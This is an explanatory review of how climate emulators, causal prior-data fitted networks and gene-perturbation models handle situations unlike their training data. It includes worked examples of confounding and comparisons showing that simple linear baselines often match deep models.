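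Kochkov and colleagues expected NeuralGCM to generalise better because its network works on single columns of the atmosphere. They first tested it on the years 2018 to 2022, with training data that ended in 2017. GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test years moved further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. The team then ran long simulations with a warmer sea surface. With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM's atmosphere responded much as physics-based climate models do, but with 4 degrees its response diverged from theirs.

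The hybrid design therefore helped only up to a point. The equations of motion hold at any temperature, but the network still has to estimate the effects of clouds, rain and radiation. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so after 4 degrees of warming it can hold about 30% more. Many columns of air would then probably fall outside the range of the network's training data.

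NeuralGCM also has no carbon dioxide input, so it can simulate the effects of a warmer sea surface but not the direct effect of extra carbon dioxide on the atmosphere. ACE2 has this input, but carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature have risen together in the historical record, so a network can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. Its developers found that its responses were not entirely realistic when they changed each one separately. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) addresses this problem with a version of ACE2 trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based atmospheric model in which researchers can change the two quantities independently.

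ACE2's developers have also trained emulators on simulations with doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. One of them, linked to a simple ocean model, accurately predicted the pattern of warming at tripled carbon dioxide, a level between those in its training data. It did much worse when carbon dioxide quadrupled suddenly. The emulated atmosphere reached its warmer state unrealistically fast, and the emulator did not conserve energy. In all the training simulations, the climate had already adjusted to its carbon dioxide level, so the data contained no examples of high carbon dioxide above an ocean that was still cool.

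## Models pretrained on simulated interventions

Climate scientists can separate the effects of carbon dioxide and a warmer sea by changing each one alone in a physics-based model. Doctors and economists usually have no such simulator, and an experiment may be too expensive or unethical. They do have tables of data on people who received a treatment and people who didn't.

Causal prior-data fitted networks estimate the effect of a treatment from a table of data. They train on millions of invented systems, where the true effect is known because a program simulated the intervention.

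### How a helpful treatment can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and half of them are severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

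Treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both severity groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall. This is because most of them are severe cases, who recover less often with or without treatment. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

To remove its influence, one takes the recovery rate within each group and weights the groups by their share of all patients:

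P(recovery | do(treat)) = ½ × 40% + ½ × 90% = 65%.

The same sum for no treatment gives ½ × 20% + ½ × 70% = 45%, so the effect is 20 points. This calculation, the back-door adjustment, works only if the table records every confounder. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case, the table wouldn't show how severe cases do without treatment.

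Now suppose nobody recorded severity, so only the last row remains. A different treatment, assigned by coin toss, that lowers recovery from 60% to 50% would produce the same row. The effect is +20 points in one system and −10 in the other, and more patients wouldn't help tell them apart. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines an effect as identifiable within a set of possible systems if any two of them that produce the same observations also have the same effect.

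Without further assumptions, the row is consistent with any effect between −55 and +45 percentage points. These limits assume that either everyone or no one in each group would have recovered under the option that group didn't get.

### Training on invented systems

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer that takes a whole table as input and predicts the outcome for a new row. The best known, TabPFN, trained on synthetic tables and makes ordinary predictions. From the last row above, it would correctly predict that a treated patient is less likely to recover, which doesn't answer the question of whether to treat. The causal versions change what the network learns to predict. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, train theirs as follows:

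1. Draw a random structural causal model, with its own graph of causes, equations and noise.
2. Simulate a table of observations, in which the model's own equations determine who gets the treatment.
3. Replace the treatment's equation with a chosen value, leave the other equations alone, and simulate the outcomes for new individuals.
4. Give the transformer the table of observations, one new individual's characteristics and the chosen treatment, and have it output a probability for each possible outcome.
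5. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of the outcome that the simulation produced.

Training repeats these steps for millions of systems. To analyse a real table, the user feeds it to the network, which returns an estimate without further training. Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and was trained in 48 hours on one ordinary graphics card.

Real data couldn't replace the simulations, because training needs the outcome under each treatment for any kind of individual. Even experiments that switch thousands of genes on or off never measure the same cell both with and without the change.

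The prior is the distribution that step 1 draws from. A well-trained network approximates an average over all the systems in the prior, weighted by how well each fits the table. Suppose severity is unrecorded and the prior contains only the helpful and the harmful treatment above, in equal numbers. Both fit the row equally well, so the estimate depends only on how common each is in the prior. It is the average of +20 and −10, which is +5, whether the table has a thousand patients or a million. If helpful treatments were nine times as common in the prior, the estimate would be +17. If the prior excluded unrecorded confounders, it would be −10.

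### What each prior allows

The three main models differ most in the systems they trained on. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) trains only on systems in which treatment depends on recorded characteristics and chance. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, a set of models, each for a different situation.

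| Model | Unrecorded confounders in the prior | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Allowed | The range of outcomes under each treatment |
| CausalPFN | Excluded | The average outcome under each treatment |
| CausalFM, back-door version | Excluded | The treatment effect |
| CausalFM, front-door version | Allowed if the table records an intermediate step that carries the whole effect | The treatment effect |
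| CausalFM, instrument version | Allowed if the table records something that influences the outcome only through the treatment | The treatment effect |

The last two versions estimate an effect without measuring severity. The front-door version could use the drug's concentration in the blood, if severity affects who gets the drug but not how the body absorbs it, and the drug works only through this concentration. The instrumental-variable version could use a lottery that decides who is offered the drug. If the treatment rate is 40 percentage points higher among winners than losers, and the recovery rate is 8 points higher, the effect of treatment is 8/0.4 = 20 points.

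When severity is missing, CausalPFN should return an effect near −10, with less uncertainty as the table grows. Do-PFN should return a wide range of outcomes. With CausalFM, the user has to know which version applies.

### What Do-PFN achieved

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than a random forest, TabPFN and a control called Dont-PFN. The control had the same prior but learned to predict ordinary observations, so the simulated interventions account for the difference between it and Do-PFN. Do-PFN also performed about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph.

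In one of the six structures, an unrecorded confounder makes the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN still had the lowest error there, and its predicted ranges, though wide, contained the true outcome about as often as they should. Robertson and colleagues think the model uses subtle patterns that hidden causes leave in the data. Measurements on a continuous scale can contain such patterns, but a table of yes-or-no outcomes like the patients' does not.

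Robertson and colleagues also tested Do-PFN on two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades. They treated as true the effects estimated by another model, which was fitted to the data using a causal graph that researchers broadly accept. Do-PFN came close to that model's estimates without seeing the graph, which is useful, but neither dataset includes an experiment that could show whether both models were wrong. They say that Do-PFN's performance depends on how well its prior reflects real systems, and they had tested this mainly on synthetic data.

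### The dispute over identifiability

Ma and colleagues object that Do-PFN's estimates can fail to converge on the true effect even when it is identifiable. Suppose the table does record severity, so the adjusted effect is 20 points. Do-PFN's prior also contains systems in which an unrecorded cause produces part of those 20 points. If such systems carried half the weight and had a true effect of 10 points on average, the estimate would converge on 15 no matter how many patients the table held. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens for any prior that includes such systems, unless the errors from those systems happen to cancel. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, for systems covered by the prior, estimates converge on the truth if and only if the prior is identifiable.

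Robertson and colleagues want Do-PFN to report more uncertainty when a causal effect can't be determined from the data, and it did so in their test with an unidentifiable effect. They don't claim that it can determine every effect.

Ma and colleagues are right about the point estimate, but their solution assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders, an assumption that Stith and colleagues note is untestable in practice. A restricted prior is better for a user with good reason to think the table records every confounder. For a user without such a reason, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a confident −10, provided that hidden causes are about as common and as strong in the prior as in reality. In doubtful cases, Ma and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

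### A bias that more data may not remove

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), a team that included developers of both CausalPFN and CausalFM, found a problem that affects identifiable priors too. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* shows that training can bias the networks towards systems with little confounding, even from recorded variables. For the patients, this would pull the estimate from +20 towards the raw difference of −10. More data doesn't reliably correct this, so the estimates and their uncertainty may never agree with those of standard statistical methods.

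Their remedy uses a correction from classical statistics:

effect = average of [ μ₁ − μ₀ + w × (y − prediction) ]

For each patient, μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted recovery rates with and without treatment, and y is the actual outcome. The weight w is 1/π for a treated patient and −1/(1 − π) for an untreated one, where π is the probability that a patient of that kind is treated.

Suppose 40% of severe cases recover with treatment and 20% without, but a model predicts 35% and 25%. Its estimated effect is then 10 points instead of 20. Of 100 severe patients, 80 were treated, and their recovery rate is 0.05 higher than predicted. Each has a weight of w = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so their weighted errors sum to 80 × 1.25 × 0.05 = 5. The 20 untreated patients have a recovery rate 0.05 lower than predicted and a weight of w = −1/0.2 = −5, so their weighted errors sum to 20 × (−5) × (−0.05) = 5. Averaged over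 the 100 patients, the total of 10 gives a correction of 10 points, which raises the estimate to the true effect of 20.

Melnychuk and colleagues apply this correction to the model's whole range of estimates. They prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected range comes to match the standard method's as the table grows. The procedure works with TabPFN but not with CausalPFN or CausalFM, which don't output the full distribution of outcomes that it needs. They left out Do-PFN because its non-identifiable prior makes it overestimate uncertainty. A later paper, *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), observes that the work introducing the causal networks had at best shown that their estimates converge, without studying how the errors behave as they do.

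### Learning both outcomes of the same patient

An average effect can hide large differences between patients. How much a treatment's benefit varies depends on how strongly a patient's outcomes with and without it are correlated:

variance of the benefit = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ is their correlation. Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of 3 days both with and without a drug. If the two times were uncorrelated, the benefit would have a standard deviation of 4.2 days, and the drug would seem to harm many people. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be only 1.3 days. Even a randomised trial can't measure this correlation, because we can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

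A simulation can produce both the factual and the counterfactual outcome for the same simulated patient. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) retrains Do-PFN, CausalPFN and *Use What You Know* on these pairs of outcomes, keeping each model's prior and architecture. *Use What You Know* is a relative of Do-PFN that can also take in whatever parts of the causal graph the user knows.

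On five datasets with simulated outcomes, joint training cut Do-PFN's average relative error in the average treatment effect from 0.89 to 0.31. The two outcomes are generated independently in these datasets, so the gain can't come from learning a correlation between them. It probably comes from training on both outcomes for each individual, which gives a less noisy measure of the effect. Joint training didn't significantly improve CausalPFN on these datasets.

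When the outcomes were correlated, the retrained Do-PFN and *Use What You Know* also gave much better ranges for individual benefits. A combined score for the width and accuracy of these ranges improved by 55% to 77% on Do-PFN's six test structures. The old models did worse even when given the true correlation.

Another test used real twins, treating each twin as a stand-in for what would have happened to the other. Joint training reduced prediction error by 22% to 48% compared with older models that relied on a guessed correlation. The older models could match this only if most of the guesses were close to the value other researchers have reported for twins.

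The learned correlation still comes from the prior, so it is only as realistic as the simulated systems. Joint training doesn't help with unrecorded severity either. Danisman and colleagues write that causal networks of this kind "do not solve causal inference" at present, and argue that benchmarks should give more weight to uncertainty.

### When the real system is unlike the prior

For these networks, distribution shift is a mismatch between the prior and the system that produced the user's table. The system may break one of the prior's assumptions, such as the absence of unrecorded confounders, or it may satisfy them all but follow equations unlike those simulated in training. Stith and colleagues found no published research on the quality of causal priors as of September 2026.

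In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests both kinds of mismatch. They simulated 40 systems, kept the true effects the same, and changed only which variables the models could see: the confounder, an intermediate step, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. They compared the causal networks with TabPFN, which isn't causal, combined with the standard formula for each situation.

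TabPFN with a formula had the lowest error in three of the four situations, and CausalFM had the lowest in the fourth, which had an instrument. TabPFN had the advantage of being newer and probably larger, since its predecessor has 58 million parameters and the causal networks have 2.7 to 20 million. CausalPFN and Do-PFN were also at a disadvantage because they received instruments and noisy measurements as ordinary columns, which they weren't designed for. Error rose sharply for most methods when the researchers hid the confounder altogether.

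They then changed the equations of each system and gave the models new data from it. In one test, they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, which does not change the treatment effect, but CausalPFN's estimates changed. In another, they doubled the treatment effect, and Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. Robertson and colleagues had noted that Do-PFN's predictions have fairly high bias and low variance. This could explain the second result if the bias pulls estimates towards effects typical of the prior. TabPFN with a formula generally did better on both tests.

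Jung and colleagues also used data from real studies. ACIC combines real patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. The job-training benchmarks use a generative model fitted to real earnings, with two different comparison groups. The last two columns of the table come from randomised trials, one of HIV drugs and one of a bonus for unemployed people who found work in Illinois. For these, they used an outcome measured before the trial began, so the true effect is zero. The table gives root mean square errors, in thousands of dollars for job training.

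| Method | ACIC | Job training, group 1 | Job training, group 2 | HIV trial | Illinois trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 1.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Do-PFN | 5.6 | 19.3 | 9.0 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| CausalFM | 4.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| TabPFN with the correction formula | 1.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TabPFN, one model for both treatments | 1.1 | 20.4 | 8.6 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

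No method was best on every test. The zero-effect tests are the only ones here with real outcomes, but any method that tends to predict small effects will score well on them. CausalFM and the single-model TabPFN did well on these tests and badly on job training. Do-PFN's error in Illinois is more serious, because it estimated an effect that couldn't exist even though random assignment had removed confounding.

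Rankings also depend on who simulates the outcomes. In a test that Ma and colleagues built from the same job-training study, the three causal networks had similar errors, from 0.48 to 0.53. With outcomes from the fitted generative model, CausalPFN's error was about a third as large as the other two networks' errors. Stith and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CausalPFN, describe such networks as matching or beating the leading methods. Jung and colleagues' results support that claim for CausalPFN on some datasets, but not for causal networks in general.

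### Finding the causal graph

The networks described so far estimate the effect of one treatment. Others are trained for causal discovery, which means inferring which variables cause which. DCD-PFN, by Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), takes one variable at a time and finds its Markov boundary, the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest useless for predicting it.

A pendulum clock shows how this can reveal the direction of a cause. The length of its rod depends on both the room's temperature and the position of a nut. Temperature and nut position are unrelated, but once the length is known, the nut position helps to predict the temperature, because a long rod with the nut turned to shorten it suggests a warm room. The boundary of temperature therefore contains both length and nut position. Removing length from the table makes nut position useless for predicting temperature,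 so it drops out of the boundary. This pattern arises when temperature and nut position both cause length, so the arrows must point towards length.

DCD-PFN repeats the removal for the variables in each boundary and assembles the results into a graph. Where the data fit either causal direction, it leaves the link without an arrow, as it would if the table contained only temperature and length.

Guan and colleagues tested the network on systems that differed from its training data in three ways at once. The graphs had a few highly connected hubs instead of evenly scattered links, the noise was stronger, and the equations included cubes and exponentials instead of random neural networks. They also used real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have an agreed network. In the table, AVICI is an earlier pretrained model that predicts the whole graph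 at once, and the last three methods are conventional algorithms.

| Method | Simulated: proposed links that are right | Simulated: true links found | Cells: proposed links that are right | Cells: true links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD-PFN | 83% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| AVICI | 48% | 17% | 29% | 10% |
| DirectLiNGAM | 98% | 18% | 83% | 25% |
| GOLEM | 98% | 18% | 67% | 30% |
| PC | 18% | 11% | 55% | 30% |

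On simulated data with 20 variables and 800 rows, DCD-PFN found the most links, but a smaller share of its proposed links were correct than with DirectLiNGAM or GOLEM. In the immune-cell data, it found 6 of the 20 agreed links and proposed no false ones. GOLEM and PC also found 6 but added three and five false links, respectively.

The cell result comes from a single small dataset, and DCD-PFN missed 14 of the 20 links. It may therefore be useful for suggesting a few links to test in the laboratory, but the absence of a link from its graph is little evidence that two molecules are unconnected.

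## Predicting what happens when genes are switched on or off

Biologists can run thousands of interventions and record the results, which doctors and economists usually can't. CRISPR tools let them silence a chosen gene in living cells (CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi) or activate it (CRISPRa). They then sequence the RNA in each cell to measure how active every gene is, known as its expression. The whole procedure is called Perturb-seq.

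Changing one gene affects others because many genes make proteins that turn other genes up or down. If gene A activates gene B, and B represses gene C, then silencing A lowers B's activity, which raises C's. Together, these links form the cell's gene regulatory network, and biologists know only parts of it.

Perturb-seq can't cover every case because people have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and the gene network differs between cell types. Researchers therefore train models to predict the expression of every gene after an experiment that nobody has run. Such an experiment can involve any of three distribution shifts: changing two genes that have only been changed one at a time, changing a gene that nobody has changed, or changing a familiar gene in a new cell type.

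### How the models represent regulation

GEARS is a graph network that links genes with similar entries in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of known gene functions. If its training data include the silencing of one ribosomal gene, the model can use that result to help predict the effect of silencing others. TxPert combines several such graphs. Poorly studied genes have few links, so this approach helps least with them, even though predictions for them would be the most valuable.

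scGPT and scFoundation are single-cell foundation models, which researchers pretrain on millions of cells that nobody has altered. In scGPT's pretraining, the network sees part of a cell's expression and fills in the rest. Researchers then fine-tune it on Perturb-seq data. They hope that genes whose expression varies together belong to the same circuits, so that the network picks up regulation along the way. But from such observations a network could equally learn to predict B from C, although silencing C would do nothing to B.

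STATE, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learns mainly from interventions. Its encoder, pretrained on unaltered cells, turns each cell's gene expression into a list of numbers. To predict the effect of silencing a gene, the model encodes a group of control cells and adds a vector representing that gene to each one. A decoder then turns the group into predicted cells, using attention layers that let each cell's prediction depend on the others. Because nobody can measure the same cell before and after the intervention, training compares the predicted group as a whole with the real one. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), the encoder was trained on 167 million cells and the decoder on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 laboratory-grown cell lines.

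In *X-Cell* (2026), a March preprint, researchers at Xaira Therapeutics attribute the poor extrapolation of earlier models to their reliance on observed rather than perturbed cells. They trained X-Cell on 25.6 million perturbed cells and gave it prior biological knowledge. Xaira reports that the model has 4.9 billion parameters and generalises zero-shot to unseen genes and cell types, but these results are the company's own. The preprint lists 16 cellular contexts in the data, while the company's announcement lists seven. The difference matters because a model can learn how responses vary between cell types only from the types it has seen.

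### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep networks with formulas that take seconds to compute. The networks were scGPT, scFoundation, GEARS, an autoencoder called CPA, and three foundation models that need an extra layer to predict perturbation effects.

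Their first test used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line. The team fine-tuned each network on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested it on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

One baseline predicted no change from the control cells. The other added up the effects of the two single genes:

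ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y(A) is the average expression of every gene when researchers activate A alone, y(B) is the same for B, and y(control) is the average in unaltered cells. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding two changes multiplies their effects. If activating A doubles a gene's expression and activating B quadruples it, the formula predicts an eightfold increase. With base-2 logarithms and a control level of 5, the predicted level is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8, three doublings above control. The formula has no parameters to fit and uses no data from cells in which both genes were activated.

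Every network had a substantially larger error than the additive formula on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Other measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

The formula does well partly because most effects are close to additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for genetic interactions, where the measured expression differs from the sum by more than chance would explain. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene, or about 4%. A network that had learned how genes regulate each other should at least predict these exceptions, which the additive formula by definition cannot.

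None of the networks predicted the interactions better than the no-change baseline. That baseline gets some right because it predicts 5 in the example, where the sum is 8, which amounts to predicting that the two effects partly mask each other. Masking was the most common interaction, at 2.3% of all values, while the two genes reinforced each other in 0.6%. The networks also predicted mostly masking. They rarely predicted reinforcement, and were even more rarely right when they did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two of the other foundation models hardly changed between perturbations.

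### Genes that nobody has changed

The additive formula doesn't apply to a single new gene, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines there. One predicts the average expression over all the perturbations in training, whichever gene is involved. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of measured expression, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b holds the average of each row. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. The model fits only W, a ten-by-ten table that connects G and P.

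This test used three CRISPRi datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a retinal cell line. No network consistently beat the linear model, or even the average. The test left out scFoundation, which needs genes that the datasets lack, and CPA, which isn't designed for unseen genes.

To check what pretraining had contributed, the researchers used the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from unaltered cells as G in the linear model. The resulting models beat the average but did not consistently beat a linear model whose descriptions came from the training data. A linear model using descriptions from scGPT or GEARS also did at least as well as the network that supplied them.

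The only approach that consistently beat all the others described the perturbed genes using data from a Perturb-seq experiment in the other cell line, with K562 data used to predict RPE1 and vice versa. Pretraining on interventions therefore helped more than pretraining on observations, which gave only a small benefit. But this is an easier kind of generalisation, because the gene had already been silenced in the other cell line. The predictions were better for genes that behave similarly in the two lines.

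The comparison is limited to four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. The team also capped fine-tuning at three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes over the data. They did ask the networks' developers to review their code.

### Why the average is hard to beat

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reached a similar result at Pfizer. Using the average of the perturbed training cells as the prediction beat GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10 on the correlation between predicted and true changes from control. On the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT did slightly better than this average, but the difference was not significant. They also found that a widely used copy of one dataset labelled some perturbed cells as controls, which could have affected any model trained or tested on it.

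Their explanation is that cells with different genes silenced look much alike, apart from the silenced gene itself. Suppose silencing gene D changes the expression of three other genes by (5, −3, −2), and silencing gene E changes it by (3, −5, 2). The average response is (4, −4, 0), which has a correlation of 0.92 with each true response. A model that always predicted this average would score highly on correlation, but its predictions would be the same for D and E.

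*Systema*, an evaluation framework by Viñas Torné and colleagues, addresses this problem. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) describes its measures. One subtracts the average perturbed response instead of the control, which leaves (1, 1, −2) for D and (−1, −1, 2) for E. The constant prediction becomes (0, 0, 0) and gets no credit. Another, centroid accuracy, is the share of other perturbations whose true profiles are further from the prediction than the correct profile is. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

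This criticism makes the average a less meaningful baseline, but it doesn't show that the networks predict well. If a score favours the shared response, a network can match the average without having learned anything about particular genes. scGPT's nearly constant predictions suggest that this happened.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, found similar results after testing 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Correlations with the raw expression levels exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, and the mildest perturbations seemed easiest to predict because the cells had barely changed. When models were scored on changes from control instead, the strongest perturbations were the easiest. Fine-tuned foundation models produced too little variation, and the longer scGPT trained, the closer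 its predictions came to the population average. Models also underestimated the effects of perturbing pairs of genes that reinforce each other. PerturbNet, built on an autoencoder, was the best at identifying which genes change when unseen genes or pairs of genes are perturbed.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, trace the problem to pretraining. Most of a cell's gene expression is unrelated to the perturbation, so a network can learn to reproduce the whole expression profile fairly well without preserving the small part that is related. They trained a simple classifier to identify the perturbation from an internal representation of the cell. It did worse with representations from three foundation models than with those from principal component analysis, a standard compression method that needs no pretraining.

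PerturbedVAE separates each cell into a background part, which should match that of control cells, and a part that responds to perturbations and follows a learned causal graph. To predict the effect of an unseen gene pair, it switches on the inputs for both genes. The reported gains over earlier methods on such pairs are large. The most important comparison is with the additive formula, which no network in the 2025 study beat.

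Another way to test whether predictions are specific is to work backwards from the cells' response to the gene that was silenced. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) reports such a test on four cell lines absent from training, with 1,157 candidate genes. A random ranking puts the right gene in the top ten about 0.9% of the time. GEARS did so 1% of the time and scGPT 4%, although neither was designed for this task. ExPert, a network built for it, reached 54%, and the paper's own linear method reached 66%. The data therefore contain gene-specific signals that carry over to new cell lines. ExPert was better than the linear method when training had included the same donor's cells under another condition.

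### New types of cell

Many medically important cells are hard to grow or alter in a laboratory, so biologists most want predictions for new cell types. In Li, You and colleagues' comparison, no model consistently predicted these well, and accuracy fell as the new cell type became less like those in the training data.

Formulas are strong competitors here as well. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, predicted how a new group of cells responds to infection or an immune signal:

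predicted average = control average + s × weighted average of the other groups' changes

Groups whose control cells resemble the new group's get more weight. The factor s adjusts the strength of the response, and the method estimates it from how active the relevant genes already are in the control cells. On each of four datasets, the formula matched or beat scGen, a standard deep model, on at least eight of nine measures. These tests involved treatments and infections, not edited genes. A separate classifier could also tell each method's simulated cells from real ones almost perfectly.

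For silenced genes, Sharma and Zelezniak propose a linear model called BiPert:

change in expression ≈ V U

U is a list of 50 numbers that describes a perturbation and stays the same in every cell line. V is a table that converts this list into changes in expression for one line. The researchers learn U from several well-studied lines, then fit V to the perturbations already measured in the new line. The model assumes that silencing a gene sets off the same underlying programs in every cell line, but that those programs affect expression differently in each.

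Each of four cell lines was held out in turn, and the models predicted the 20% of perturbations reserved for testing. BiPert's predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the true changes, compared with 0.38 for COMPASS-X, an earlier linear method. STATE also did worse than BiPert. On a harder pair of cell lines, BiPert scored 0.25 and COMPASS-X 0.12. TabICL, a foundation model for tables that also received six sets of facts about genes, scored 0.48 and 0.24, almost the same as BiPert.

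BiPert's performance in a new cell line depends on how many measured perturbations are available for that line. BiPert-FS, a version for small samples, starts from the average response in the other lines and learns only a small correction to it.

| Method | 10 measured | 25 measured | 50 measured | 100 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other lines | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
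| COMPASS-X | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| BiPert | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| BiPert-FS | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.366 |

With ten measurements, the best method improved on the plain average by only 0.035. BiPert therefore relies on some experiments in the new cell line, and it can't predict the effect of a gene that nobody has silenced in any line.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, examined STATE's decoder to find out why linear models perform about as well as STATE. They trained the decoder with three different encoders, including Tahoe-x1, a 3-billion-parameter model that Gandhi, Javadi and colleagues (2025) trained on perturbed cells. They trained on all the perturbations in three cell lines and some of those in a fourth, then tested on the rest of the fourth line's perturbations.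 The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true changes. A response counts as unlike any in training if its cosine distance, a measure of difference in pattern, from every training response exceeds 0.5.

| Predictor | All test perturbations | Responses unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| CPA | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| STATE's decoder and encoder | 0.37 | 0.09 |
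| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| STATE's decoder, scGPT encoder | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| STATE's decoder, Tahoe-x1 encoder | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Of the three decoders, only the one with the Tahoe-x1 encoder beat its linear regression, but on unfamiliar responses all three did worse than their linear regressions. The strong result for Tahoe-x1 fits the earlier finding that pretraining on interventions helps, though the encoders also differ in other ways.

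The researchers traced the signal to the decoder's first attention layer. For a given perturbation, this layer adds nearly the same vector to every cell, and the rest of the decoder uses the vector's direction to tell perturbations apart. Restricting the layer's output to 4 to 32 fixed directions, estimated from the training perturbations, did not change accuracy. The decoder can therefore recombine response patterns from training, but it predicts poorly when a response needs a new one. Silencing RPL6, which encodes a ribosomal protein, has effects much like those of silencing other ribosomal genes, and the decoder predicted them well. SNAPC5 has no similar gene in the training data, and the decoder predicted the effects of silencing it poorly with all three encoders.

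The bottleneck can't be the only cause, since the linear regressions and CPA also lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar responses. A shortage of similar examples would hurt any of these methods.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues use the pattern to flag predictions that may be unreliable. They measure how far a predicted response lies from the nearest training response, which requires no new experiment. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, close to the 0.88 for the same distance measured from the true response. It can help a laboratory decide which predictions to trust, but those will mostly resemble known biology, so surprising results will still have to come from experiments.

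### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute runs an annual competition in which it withholds experimental results until teams have submitted their predictions. In 2025, teams had to predict the effects of silencing unseen genes in one line of human embryonic stem cells, using other perturbations of the same cells as training data. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models had a higher average error per gene than the baseline. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures, which tested whether predictions for different genes could be told apart and whether a model picked out the right genes as changed. Exaggerating every predicted change raised the first of these scores. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes simple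 transformations that sometimes gave random data a better score than the top models.

The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained single-cell network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training set. They reported that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines. A statistical method that averaged measured responses from other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines, came third. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) explains how a regression model first described in 1970 led the table for a time and finished 15th.

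The 2026 task was much harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines, three of them used for the final ranking, given only data on unaltered cells from each line. The organisers provided no training set and combined six measures in the final score to make it harder to exploit any one of them.

The sequencing-machine maker Illumina (2026) announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won the Arc virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports that the top seven teams all drew on real experiments. Because the score combines six measures, it doesn't show how close the predictions came to replacing an experiment.

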